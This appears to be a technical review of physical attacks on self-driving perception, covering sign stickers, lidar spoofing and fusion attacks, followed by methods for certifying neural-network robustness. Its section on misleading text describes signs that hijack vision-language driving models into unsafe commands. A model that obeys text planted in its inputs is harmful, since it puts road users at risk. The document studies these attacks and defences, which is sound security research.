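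In work presented at a security symposium in February 2025, Wang and colleagues tested how general such results are. They used four production cars of model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They reproduced RP2 and two later sticker attacks, developed each on two surrogate networks, and applied the results to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Each car approached at 5 mph from about 50 metres, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each.

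| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign for 60 seconds | Attacks that worked, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, and the cars recognised every unaltered sign. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' transfer tests. Transfer rates in those tests did not predict which attack would work on a car. RP2 had the lowest rate of the three but was one of the two successes, while the attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

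With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail in all three one time in eight, so some of the attacks that scored zero may work occasionally. The slow speed may also matter, because a faster car records fewer images of the sign before passing it, which could favour a hiding attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, because the estimate counts all sales by five brands and they tested one model from each of four.

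### Projected light and lidar spoofing

Attacks that use light leave nothing behind on the road. People cannot see infrared light, but a camera may record it, and a 2024 study used infrared laser reflections to interfere with traffic sign recognition. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues cite this study in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* as a reason not to rely on cameras when lidar is under attack.

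Attackers can also mislead lidar with light, which researchers call spoofing. A stronger external laser can overwrite the genuine returns, so that the sensor records a surface where there is none or misses one that is there. Early work on creating false objects, including a 2019 experiment by Cao, Xiao and colleagues, relied on features of older sensors. Until recently, nobody had shown spoofing under realistic driving conditions. In the earlier physical experiments that Sato and colleagues list, the attacker was never more than 15 metres away and no target approached faster than 5 km/h.

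Sato and colleagues presented much more demanding tests in February 2025. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. A roadside device, ten metres from the pedestrian, targeted the lidar from up to 110 metres away in an attempt to erase the pedestrian from the lidar's data. The team made four runs at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. They tested two commercial lidars, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, each with a publicly available detector.

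The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The "no attack" columns show how often the detector missed the pedestrian, calculated from the detection rates in the paper.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack success | Horizon, missed with no attack | AT128, attack success | AT128, missed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
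| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The attack clearly affected the Horizon at every distance beyond ten metres, and higher speed did not weaken the effect. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A half-second reaction adds about 8 metres, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres cannot stop in time.

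With the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, it was counted as successful half the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. The detector was too unreliable within 30 metres to show what effect the attack had.

No driving software controlled the car in those runs. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small research vehicle that had an older lidar and ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. In an attack at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended. These are the first such demonstrations on a vehicle that was driving itself, though the speeds were low and the vehicle was not a production model.

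Lidar can also be attacked without lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide a car from a moving vehicle's lidar in more than 80 per cent of attempts, but the vehicle was travelling below 10 km/h and the attacker had to be within four metres. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) showed in the CARLA driving simulator that mirrors can add objects to a lidar's data or remove them. Mirrors need no electronics and do not have to be aimed at a moving target, so they would be a more practical threat if the effect also occurs on real roads.

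Spoofing can also corrupt a car's estimate of its own position, which many systems compute by matching lidar data to a map. In road tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) induced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common matching algorithms. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to city streets and interiors, where earlier versions had often failed because there were many landmarks.

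### Disturbances that reach several sensors

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a structured survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), examined 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025. Most of these attacks target one sensor at a time. Only a few target the software that combines data from several sensors, even though manufacturers rely on it for redundancy.

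Those few studies take two approaches. Some use a single physical object to disturb camera, lidar and radar together, so that their readings agree. Others alter one sensor's data to fit what another records. In the "frustum attack" of Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), the false lidar points are consistent with the camera image, so comparing the two does not reveal the attack. According to Sato and colleagues, the physical part of that work used a stationary lidar five metres away.

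Khan and colleagues simulated a combined attack of their own, in which infrared light affects the camera while spoofing affects the lidar. It produced a false object that both sensors appeared to detect. The simulation supports their argument that fusion can be attacked, but it does not show that anyone could keep the two effects aligned on a moving car. They list the lack of real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

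### Misleading text

Some newer driving systems pass camera images to a model that processes both images and language, answers questions about the scene and chooses an action. The model also processes any words in the images and may treat them as instructions. *CHAI* (2025), by Luis Burbano and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, tested this with signs whose wording and colours a program selected.

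In the driving task, the car is at a crossing while people walk across, and the correct command is to brake. The team tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, on photographs they had not used to develop the signs. They also printed signs and placed them in a university corridor, where a second robot blocked a small robot car's path. The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted.

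| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

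GPT-4o was the more vulnerable model, which *CHAI* attributes to its better text recognition. In one case it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but still output the command to proceed, citing the sign. The sign's wording affected the attack's success more than its colours did. Norms are of little use here, because two signs that differ by a few letters can be almost the same size in any norm and have opposite effects.

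UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports "81.8% success on driverless cars". That figure comes from tests on photographs, with no driverless car involved. The robot results also count commands given in response to images, taken from the robot's camera in varied positions and lighting, and do not measure driving speed or stopping distance. The two models tested date from 2024, and neither is a production driving system. Their results may not hold for other vision-language driving systems. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), which sets up a comparison of such systems in the CARLA simulator, cites surveys that identify more than 20 designs.

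### Why success on research models often fails to carry over

Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location, rather than relying only on the current image. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four still responded as if the sign were there.

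Hiding a sign is much harder when the car remembers signs it has already detected. Suppose a car has five chances to detect a sign and an attack works on each with a probability of one half, independently of the others. To hide the sign, the attack has to work all five times, which happens in 3.1 per cent of approaches. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once, which happens in 96.9 per cent. Averaging over images, as most earlier papers did, gives both attacks a success rate of 50 per cent. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory taken into account, some attacks with published success rates between 50 and 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even with white-box access.

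Memory cannot fully explain the results, though, because car C1 has no such memory and resisted all six attacks, while C2 has it and was fooled by two. The networks must also differ in ways that affect their resistance to attack, but the manufacturers do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell which differences protected C1. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and a sample of four cars does not support a stronger claim.

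Older attacks also rely on assumptions that do not hold for newer sensors. To place a false object at a chosen spot, an attacker must predict where the lidar will measure next, and many recent lidars vary their timing at random. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They consider it difficult to create a false object within five metres of a car that has modern sensors and a robust detector. An object further away may not make the car brake hard. They think a moving false object at medium range is more feasible, because the tracking software can keep following it through frames in which the spoofing fails, and the prediction software may then predict that it will enter the car's path.

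Some attacks have also worked on commercial products. Two sticker attacks reliably hid a stop sign from C2, and Wang and colleagues reported this to its manufacturer. They also mention two earlier papers that each claimed success on one production model. The first, from 2022, did not identify the car, and its attack is the one that failed on all four cars in the later tests. The second, from 2024, made a Tesla detect false signs, which is easier than hiding real ones when a car has memory. Sato and colleagues spoofed commercial lidars at 60 km/h, but a robotaxi company may protect its vehicles in ways that the team could not test. Before publishing, the team informed companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

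### Defences and how they have held up

Sensor fusion is the obvious defence, since an attack on the lidar leaves the camera and the radar untouched. Its value depends on how the software resolves disagreements between sensors. If the software reports an object only when two sensors agree, an attacker can hide the object by fooling either one. If it accepts a detection from a single sensor, fooling that sensor is enough to create a false object. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat fusion as a stage where an error gets through only when the manipulated sensor outweighs the others.

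Sato and colleagues accept that cameras and radar could reduce the threat, but argue that fusion is "far from being sufficient as a defense" and cite their successful attack on Autoware.ai. That test does not support the claim, because the vehicle found obstacles by grouping lidar points without checking them against data from another type of sensor. Attacks designed to keep the sensors consistent provide better evidence against fusion, but they have had little testing on moving vehicles.

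Sign memory protects a car against attacks that hide signs, but a false sign that appears for a second can stay in memory until the car has passed it. A physical check on the car's own movement looks more promising for localisation. Nagata and colleagues compare the position derived from lidar with dead reckoning, an estimate based on the car's measured acceleration and rotation, which an outside laser does not affect. They report that this detects spoofing accurately, including their own attack, and limits the resulting position error. The same team designed the attack and the defence, so an independent test would be useful.

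Hardening a lidar with random timing is effective against attacks that have to predict its scan, but less so against attacks that overpower the genuine returns. Some lidars resist the latter with pulse fingerprinting, which gives the outgoing pulses a pattern so that the sensor can reject light that lacks it. In indoor tests by Sato and colleagues, an older removal attack erased at most about 20 per cent of the points from two lidars with this feature. Manufacturers had added it to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, rather than for security.

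An attack adapted to fingerprinting erased 96 per cent of the points from one of these sensors and all from the other. Outdoors, with everything stationary, it kept a detector from finding a real car 12 metres away in 98 per cent of cases over 15 seconds. A third lidar's fingerprinting was so simple that even the older attack got past it. Stronger authentication would need either more laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, or some of the power used for measuring distance, which would shorten the sensor's range.

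Sato and colleagues also recommend that cars detect the attack and slow down. Removal attacks leave a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data. The researchers expect this pattern to be easy to recognise, but they did not build or test a detector. Defences against misleading text are at an even earlier stage. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz propose future work on authenticating written instructions and checking them against the vehicle's task and safety.

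### Attacks outside research

Researchers carried out all these attacks as experiments. The reviews by Khan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues covered academic papers but not police files or crash records, so they cannot show whether anyone has attacked a vehicle's perception on a public road. An investigator might also struggle to recognise such an attack. A laser, unlike a sticker on a sign, leaves no mark, and the car's log might show only that the detector failed to report a pedestrian.

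Motive is equally hard to judge. Someone who only wants to cause a crash can throw a rock, which is much cheaper than the equipment in the 60 km/h tests. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead want to damage the reputation of automated driving by making the technology appear to fail. Engineers cannot estimate how often anyone will act on that motive. They can use weather records to estimate how often a car will meet dense fog, but no comparable record exists for attackers, and publishing an attack method may change their number.

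## The smallest disturbance that changes a decision

The robustness radius of an input is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the decision on that input. No smaller disturbance changes the decision, whether it is accidental or chosen by an attacker. This makes the radius useful to engineers, who can't predict which disturbance an attacker will choose.

### One threshold, two descriptions

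Let f(x) be the class with the highest score for input x, and let ‖δ‖ be the size of a disturbance δ in some chosen norm. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition of local robustness. A network is robust at x up to size ε if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The robustness radius r(x) is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which this equality fails. Cheng and colleagues start from the maximum disturbance that a network always tolerates, which gives the same number. If the smallest disturbance that changes the decision has size 5, the network tolerates everything below 5, and the limit can't be higher because it would then include that disturbance. Cheng and colleagues count an exact tie between two classes as a lost decision, so the network tolerates every size strictly below the radius but not the radius itself.

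One successful attack of size 7 proves that the robustness radius is at most 7. Proving that the radius is at least 3 takes a mathematical argument covering every disturbance below 3, because even a thousand failed attacks of size 3 leave other disturbances untested. A size established by such an argument is called a certified radius. It can never exceed the robustness radius, but it may be well below it.

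The radius does not show whether the original decision was right. A network that labels a child as a litter bin may keep that label under very large disturbances.

### A classifier with three inputs

Suppose a linear classifier has three inputs and gives "pedestrian" a margin of 0.6 over "cyclist". Changing the inputs by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ changes the margin to

0.6 + 0.5δ₁ − 0.2δ₂ + 0.1δ₃

The decision is lost when this reaches zero, so a disturbance has to take away 0.6.

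| Norm | Calculation | Radius | Smallest disturbance that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) | 0.75 | (−0.75, +0.75, −0.75) |
| L2 | 0.6 ÷ √(0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) | 1.10 | (−1.0, +0.4, −0.2) |
| L1 | 0.6 ÷ 0.5 | 1.2 | (−1.2, 0, 0) |

Under L-infinity, every input can change by the full amount, so all three weights count. Under L1, the limit applies to the sum of the sizes of the changes, so it is most efficient to change only the input with the largest weight. The smallest L2 disturbance changes each input in proportion to its weight. With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for every rival class and keeps the smallest result.

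All three radii describe the same classifier at the same input, and the norm also determines what the most harmful disturbance looks like. Under L1 it tends to change a few pixels strongly, and under L-infinity it tends to change the whole image faintly. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) shows this pattern on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. An L1 disturbance of 5 spread evenly over one of these images changes each pixel by only about 0.006.

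Robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that a network that resisted L-infinity disturbances was highly susceptible to L2 disturbances and to changes in a few pixels.

Dividing the margin by the weights works because a linear classifier has the same slope everywhere. Most modern networks contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit puts a kink in the network's response. Suppose that, when one input changes by δ, the margin becomes

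0.6 − 0.5δ − 2 × max(0, δ − 0.5)

Dividing the margin by the slope at the starting point gives an estimated radius of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. But at δ = 0.5 the margin is 0.35, and from there it falls five times as fast, so it reaches zero at δ = 0.64. The simple formula therefore gives almost twice the true radius. An exact method must account for every kink that a disturbance could reach.

### A bound for the whole network

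A radius computed for one photograph of a pedestrian applies only to that photograph. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the network itself, intended partly as a contract between sensor and network. The smallest radius over all possible inputs is unsuitable because it is always zero or close to it. Some inputs lie exactly on the border between two classes, where a disturbance of any size can change the decision.

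Their solution is to consider only inputs that the network classifies with some confidence. For one class *m*, such as "pedestrian", the definition has three parts:

- The input can be anything, provided that *m* is at least α times as probable as every other class.
- The disturbance can be anything, and its size is its L1 norm.
- The bound Φ for class *m* is the largest value such that no disturbance below it lets *k* or more other classes draw level with *m* or overtake it.

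The network-wide bound is the smallest Φ over all classes. One class with a low bound therefore determines the result for the whole network.

The factor α excludes borderline cases. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a network gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.35 and the digit 0 a probability of 0.34. The ratio is 1.03, so setting α to 1.1 excludes this image. They also say that α = 25 leaves only inputs whose most likely class has a probability above 0.95. This is true for two classes, where that probability is at least 25/26, or about 0.96. But with ten digits, each of the other nine can have 1/25 of the top digit's probability, so the top probability can be as low as 25/34, or about 0.74.

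When the rank *k* is 1, the bound is the smallest robustness radius over the confident inputs, meaning the smallest disturbance that changes the decision on any of them. Cheng and colleagues used *k* = 2 in their experiments, which counts a failure only when two classes overtake the original winner. "Pedestrian" can therefore drop to second place behind "cyclist" without counting as a failure. Pushing two classes past the winner takes at least as large a disturbance as pushing one, so their published bounds may be higher than the disturbance that changes the decision. A vehicle that brakes differently for pedestrians and cyclists needs the bound for *k* = 1.

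To compute Φ, Cheng and colleagues turn "the largest disturbance always tolerated" into a search for the smallest one that succeeds:

- Minimise |ε₁| + |ε₂| + … + |ε_d|, the total change to the *d* inputs.
- For the input *a*, class *m* must be at least α times as probable as every other class.
- For the input *a* + ε, at least *k* other classes must be at least as probable as *m*.

The computer searches over both the input *a* and the disturbance ε, so the result holds for the whole network. This also makes the problem much larger, because the network's arithmetic has to be included twice, once for *a* and once for the disturbed input.

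### Turning a network into linear constraints

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for these problems are well developed, and Cheng and colleagues used IBM's CPLEX. Linear constraints can express much of a network, because every unit begins with a weighted sum, but on their own they cannot express the ReLU step, whose graph has a kink.

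Let *z* be the weighted sum and *y* = max(0, *z*) the output. The encoding adds a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1, and a constant *M* that is at least as large as *z* can ever be in either direction. Six constraints then replace the ReLU:

- *y* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ *z*
- *z* ≤ *Mb* and *z* ≥ −*M*(1 − *b*)
- *y* ≤ *z* + *M*(1 − *b*) and *y* ≤ *Mb*

If *b* = 1, the constraints force *z* to be at least 0 and *y* to equal *z*. If *b* = 0, they force *z* to be at most 0 and *y* to equal 0. The variable *b* therefore selects which half of the ReLU applies, and *M* keeps the other half's constraints from having any effect.

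Any sufficiently large *M* gives the right answer, but a very large one makes the solver slow. The solver first lets *b* take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the task into an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. It can often use the result to rule out whole groups of switch settings without trying them. The relaxed output *y* can be as high as (*z* + *M*) ÷ 2. If *z* is −1, the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach 0.75 with *M* = 2.5 and 4,999.5 with *M* = 10,000. With the larger *M*, the relaxed problem approximates the network so poorly that the solver can rule out very little.

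Interval arithmetic gives a smaller *M*. Suppose that *z* = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible value is 0 − 3 + 0.5 = −2.5 and the highest is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so *M* = 2.5 is enough. These limits are then used to calculate the limits for the next layer. If the constant were 3.5 instead of 0.5, *z* would lie between 0.5 and 5.5, so the unit would always be active and the encoding could drop its switch. This method requires limits on the inputs, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, but pixel values always lie within a fixed range.

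The limits become too wide in deeper layers because interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both output x₁ and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Cheng and colleagues narrow the limits by solving many small mixed-integer programs, each covering several layers at once. They also have the solver settle the switches in the first layer before those in deeper layers, since the first layer affects all the others.

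The softmax layer can be left out with no loss of accuracy, even though no set of linear constraints can reproduce its exponential function. The definition uses only ratios of probabilities, which correspond to differences between scores. For example, "at least 1.7 times as probable" becomes "a score at least ln 1.7, or about 0.53, higher", which is a linear constraint.

Two smaller changes complete the program. A new variable that must be at least ε and at least −ε replaces each absolute value, and minimising reduces it to exactly |ε|. One more switch per rival class, with at least *k* of them on, encodes the rank condition. For ReLU networks, the solution equals Φ exactly. Cheng and colleagues also handle arctangent-based units, but only approximately, and the computed bound then underestimates Φ, which is the safe direction.

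### What the 2017 experiments computed

Cheng and colleagues computed Φ for two kinds of small network. One controls a simulated agent that has to find apples and avoid poison. The other controls a car in a highway game, using a grid map of the surrounding traffic to choose whether to change lane, accelerate or slow down. Neither uses camera images. The table gives all nine results.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Class | α | Bound Φ (L1) | Threads | Seconds |
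|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1537 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3006 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7666 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2730 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Agent | 27 | 15 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.6904 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Highway | 30 | 70 | 0 | 4.0 | 11.3475 | 360 | 422 |
| Highway | 30 | 70 | 3 | 78.0 | 69.9109 | 360 | 86 |
| Highway | 45 | 70 | 2 | 13.5 | 7.6226 | 360 | 124 |
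| Highway | 60 | 70 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.8089 | 360 | 2,247 |

In the first four rows, only α changes, and the bound rises from 0.1537 to 1.2730, so anyone who quotes such a bound has to quote α with it. Over these rows, the required margin, ln α, grows by a factor of 5.6 and the bound by a factor of 8.3. For a purely linear classifier with unlimited inputs, both would grow by the same factor, so the difference must come from the network's kinks or from the limits on its inputs.

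The highway results are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues say that their method sometimes needs a high α to finish, because a high α leaves fewer inputs to search. Computing the bound of 69.9 took 86 seconds, but the bound covers only inputs for which the network assigns one action a probability at least 78 times that of any other. The run with the lowest α in this group took the longest, over 37 minutes on 360 threads, though that network also had the most inputs.

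None of the nine rows is a bound for a whole network. Such a bound would require Φ for every class at the same α, but Cheng and colleagues report at most two classes for any network size, at different values of α. They define a measure for a whole network but report no value for it.

For images, they only checked whether any disturbance below a given size could change the decision on a single image, using networks trained on MNIST digits of 24 × 24 pixels. Two such checks can bracket the radius. For one image of a 3, the 100-neuron network passed the check at size 0.05 and failed it at 0.075, so the radius lies between those sizes. Each check was limited to an hour on 12 threads, and the table counts those that ran out of time.

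| Encoding | 100 hidden neurons, 10 checks | 200 hidden neurons, 10 checks |
|---|---|---|
| *M* = 10,000 everywhere | 1 | 7 |
| *M* from interval arithmetic | 1 | 6 |
| Limits from several layers at once, first-layer switches first | 0 | 2 |

Interval arithmetic alone rescued only one of the original eight checks, while the refined version rescued six. This supports the argument for a small *M*, and it also suggests that plain intervals are already too loose in networks with two to four hidden layers. However, the refinement slowed one easy check from 0.3 seconds to 152. More computing power helped up to a point, but going from 32 to 64 threads brought no improvement on the 200-neuron problems.

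Cheng and colleagues say their results demonstrate "scalability and possible applicability" to real-world networks, but also call the work "only a first tiny step". The second description is more accurate, because their images have 576 input values, while a nuScenes camera image has millions.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, made more progress on whole networks by fixing the disturbance instead of solving for it. They compute how confident a network must be for that disturbance never to change its decision. Confidence here is the margin between scores, so it plays the same role as ln α. The disturbance can be a blackened square, a shift of the image or a change in brightness, which are all closer to real faults than a disturbance with a small L1 norm.

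Their program, VHAGaR, also needs two copies of the network, but it uses what they have in common. If the disturbance blackens one pixel, every first-layer unit that does not take that pixel as input has the same value in both copies, so the two switches for that unit become one. For an MNIST network with 540 neurons and one blackened patch, VHAGaR found the exact answer in 72 seconds. When it runs out of time, it still returns an upper and a lower limit on the answer. After three hours, these were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an older verifier. The networks were still small image classifiers, not detectors.

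### Why exact answers are hard

A network with 70 ReLU units has 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible combinations of on/off settings, and two copies of it have about 10⁴². For any one combination, the problem is linear and easy to solve. Solvers are useful because they can skip most combinations.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks. It leaves open whether each unit is active or inactive for as long as possible, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. They also used it to find upper and lower bounds on the smallest disturbance that changes the network's advice at five chosen inputs. At one of these, proving that no L-infinity disturbance up to 0.01 changed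 the advice took 6 seconds, while the proof for 0.1 took about four hours. A version of this check that covered all inputs worked only on small networks.

Katz and colleagues also argued that no solver is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Here, a solution is a disturbance that changes the decision, and checking it means running the network once. A safety engineer wants to show that no such disturbance exists, and nobody knows a comparably short check for that claim.

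The argument uses a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Katz and colleagues translate each condition into a ReLU formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Adding up the results for all *n* conditions gives *n* exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast as well.

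The published proof had a gap, because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a check that was meant to keep each input close to one end:

max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, x − 0.9) must lie between 0 and 0.1

(They write a small ε where this example has 0.1.) At x = 0.5, however, the expression equals 0, which the check allows. Setting every input to 0.5 therefore satisfies every condition in every puzzle, including puzzles with no solution. Requiring the expression to equal exactly 0.1 would fix this, since only x = 0 and x = 1 do that. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, so the conclusion stands. They also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

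Researchers have looked for ways around this result, with little success:

- *Accepting a rough answer.* According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no fast method can guarantee an L1 radius to within a factor of roughly ln *n* for every network with *n* neurons, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. For 100,000 neurons, that factor is about 11.5.
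- *Using few inputs.* Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that the running time still grows steeply with each added input. Under a standard assumption, no general method does much better than going through the network's linear pieces one at a time.
- *Hoping that hard networks are freaks.* Perhaps they depend on exact weights that would never occur by chance. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, constructs networks that remain hard after every weight has received random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

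The difficulty comes from the network's kinks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that for purely linear networks, such questions about inputs are linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently.

These results describe the worst case over all possible networks. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and some large ones have proved manageable. The mixed-integer verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) handled networks with over 100,000 ReLU units, one image at a time. For one MNIST classifier and L-infinity disturbances up to 0.1, it found a successful disturbance for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

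The problem's hardness makes running times unpredictable in practice. When Cheng and colleagues checked the 200-neuron network, one check took under three seconds with the crudest encoding, and two did not finish in an hour with the best one. Developers cannot plan a release around a proof without knowing roughly how long it will take, which is one reason work on larger networks relies on faster methods that give only estimates or lower limits.

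### Images no camera would record

A bound over all inputs also covers inputs that are not pictures of anything. If each pixel has 256 levels, there are about 10¹³⁸⁷ different images of 24 × 24 pixels, and nearly all of them look like television static. The solver searches these too, so the weakest point it finds may be a patch of static that the network labels "pedestrian", next to an almost identical patch that it labels "cyclist".

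Raising α does not reliably remove such images, because networks can also classify noise with high confidence. The MNIST network examined in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* assigned unrecognisable images to a digit with high certainty. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their method includes "meaningless noise". Excluding it would require a formal description of meaningful images, which they note generally does not exist. A formal description of every possible street scene would remove much of the need for a trained network.

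Including static in the search makes the bound cautious. The search covers everything a camera can record, so the smallest radius over real images cannot be lower than the smallest over all images. If the network-wide bound is comfortably large, including static does no harm. A tiny bound is harder to interpret. The solver returns the pair of images that produced it, so an engineer can inspect them. If they show static, the bound is too pessimistic for real images, but the engineer can't tell by how much, because the next-worst pair might be a real crossing at dusk.

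The confidence condition has the opposite effect, because it also excludes real images. When a pedestrian is distant and in fog, the pedestrian class may lead by less than ln α, and the bound then does not apply. A high α therefore excludes the scenes where a small disturbance is most likely to change the decision.

Measuring the radius on a set of recorded images avoids images that look like static, but the result holds only for the recorded images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared this approach with a search over all inputs, looking for the most confident decision that each disturbance could still overturn in each network. On average, VHAGaR's search over all inputs found cases with 9.2 times the margin of the worst case in a sampled dataset. Some of this difference may come from static and some from realistic images missing from the dataset. The comparison cannot separate these two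 sources, so the true figure for street scenes lies between the dataset result and the full-search result.

The problem is less serious when a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues tested receive five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Almost any combination within the permitted ranges describes a possible encounter. In a car, these inputs are more like the list of objects sent to the planner than the camera image that a network has to turn into that list.

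## Estimating that disturbance for larger networks and object detectors

Exact methods rarely finish on networks large enough to process camera images, but engineers can still bound the robustness radius. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof gives a lower bound, called the certified radius. The gap between them is the remaining uncertainty about the true radius.

### Attacks from above, proofs from below

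A classifier with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show both limits. Its margin is

0.3 − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁)

At the input (0.5, 0.5) both units output zero, so the margin is 0.3. Raising x₁ by 0.2 and lowering x₂ by 0.2 makes the first unit output 0.4, and the margin falls to −0.1. The L-infinity radius is therefore at most 0.2.

Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit. If each input can change by up to ε, then x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −2ε and 2ε. Each unit outputs at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 4ε. This is positive when ε is below 0.075, which is the certified radius.

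That limit is too conservative because one of the two units always outputs zero, so they can't both output 2ε. Splitting the problem into two cases, according to which input is larger, removes the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs zero and the margin is at least 0.3 − 2ε. The other case gives the same result, so no disturbance below 0.15 changes the decision. The disturbance (+0.15, −0.15) brings the margin to zero, which counts as a lost decision, so the true radius is 0.15.

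The usual attack on a real network is projected gradient descent. The program computes how the margin changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, brings the total change back within the permitted size and repeats. At exactly (0.5, 0.5), both units of the small classifier are at their kinks, where common software sets the slope to zero, so the attack would not move. From (0.51, 0.49), it moves straight toward the weak point. Because the result can depend on the starting point, attackers restart from many random points.

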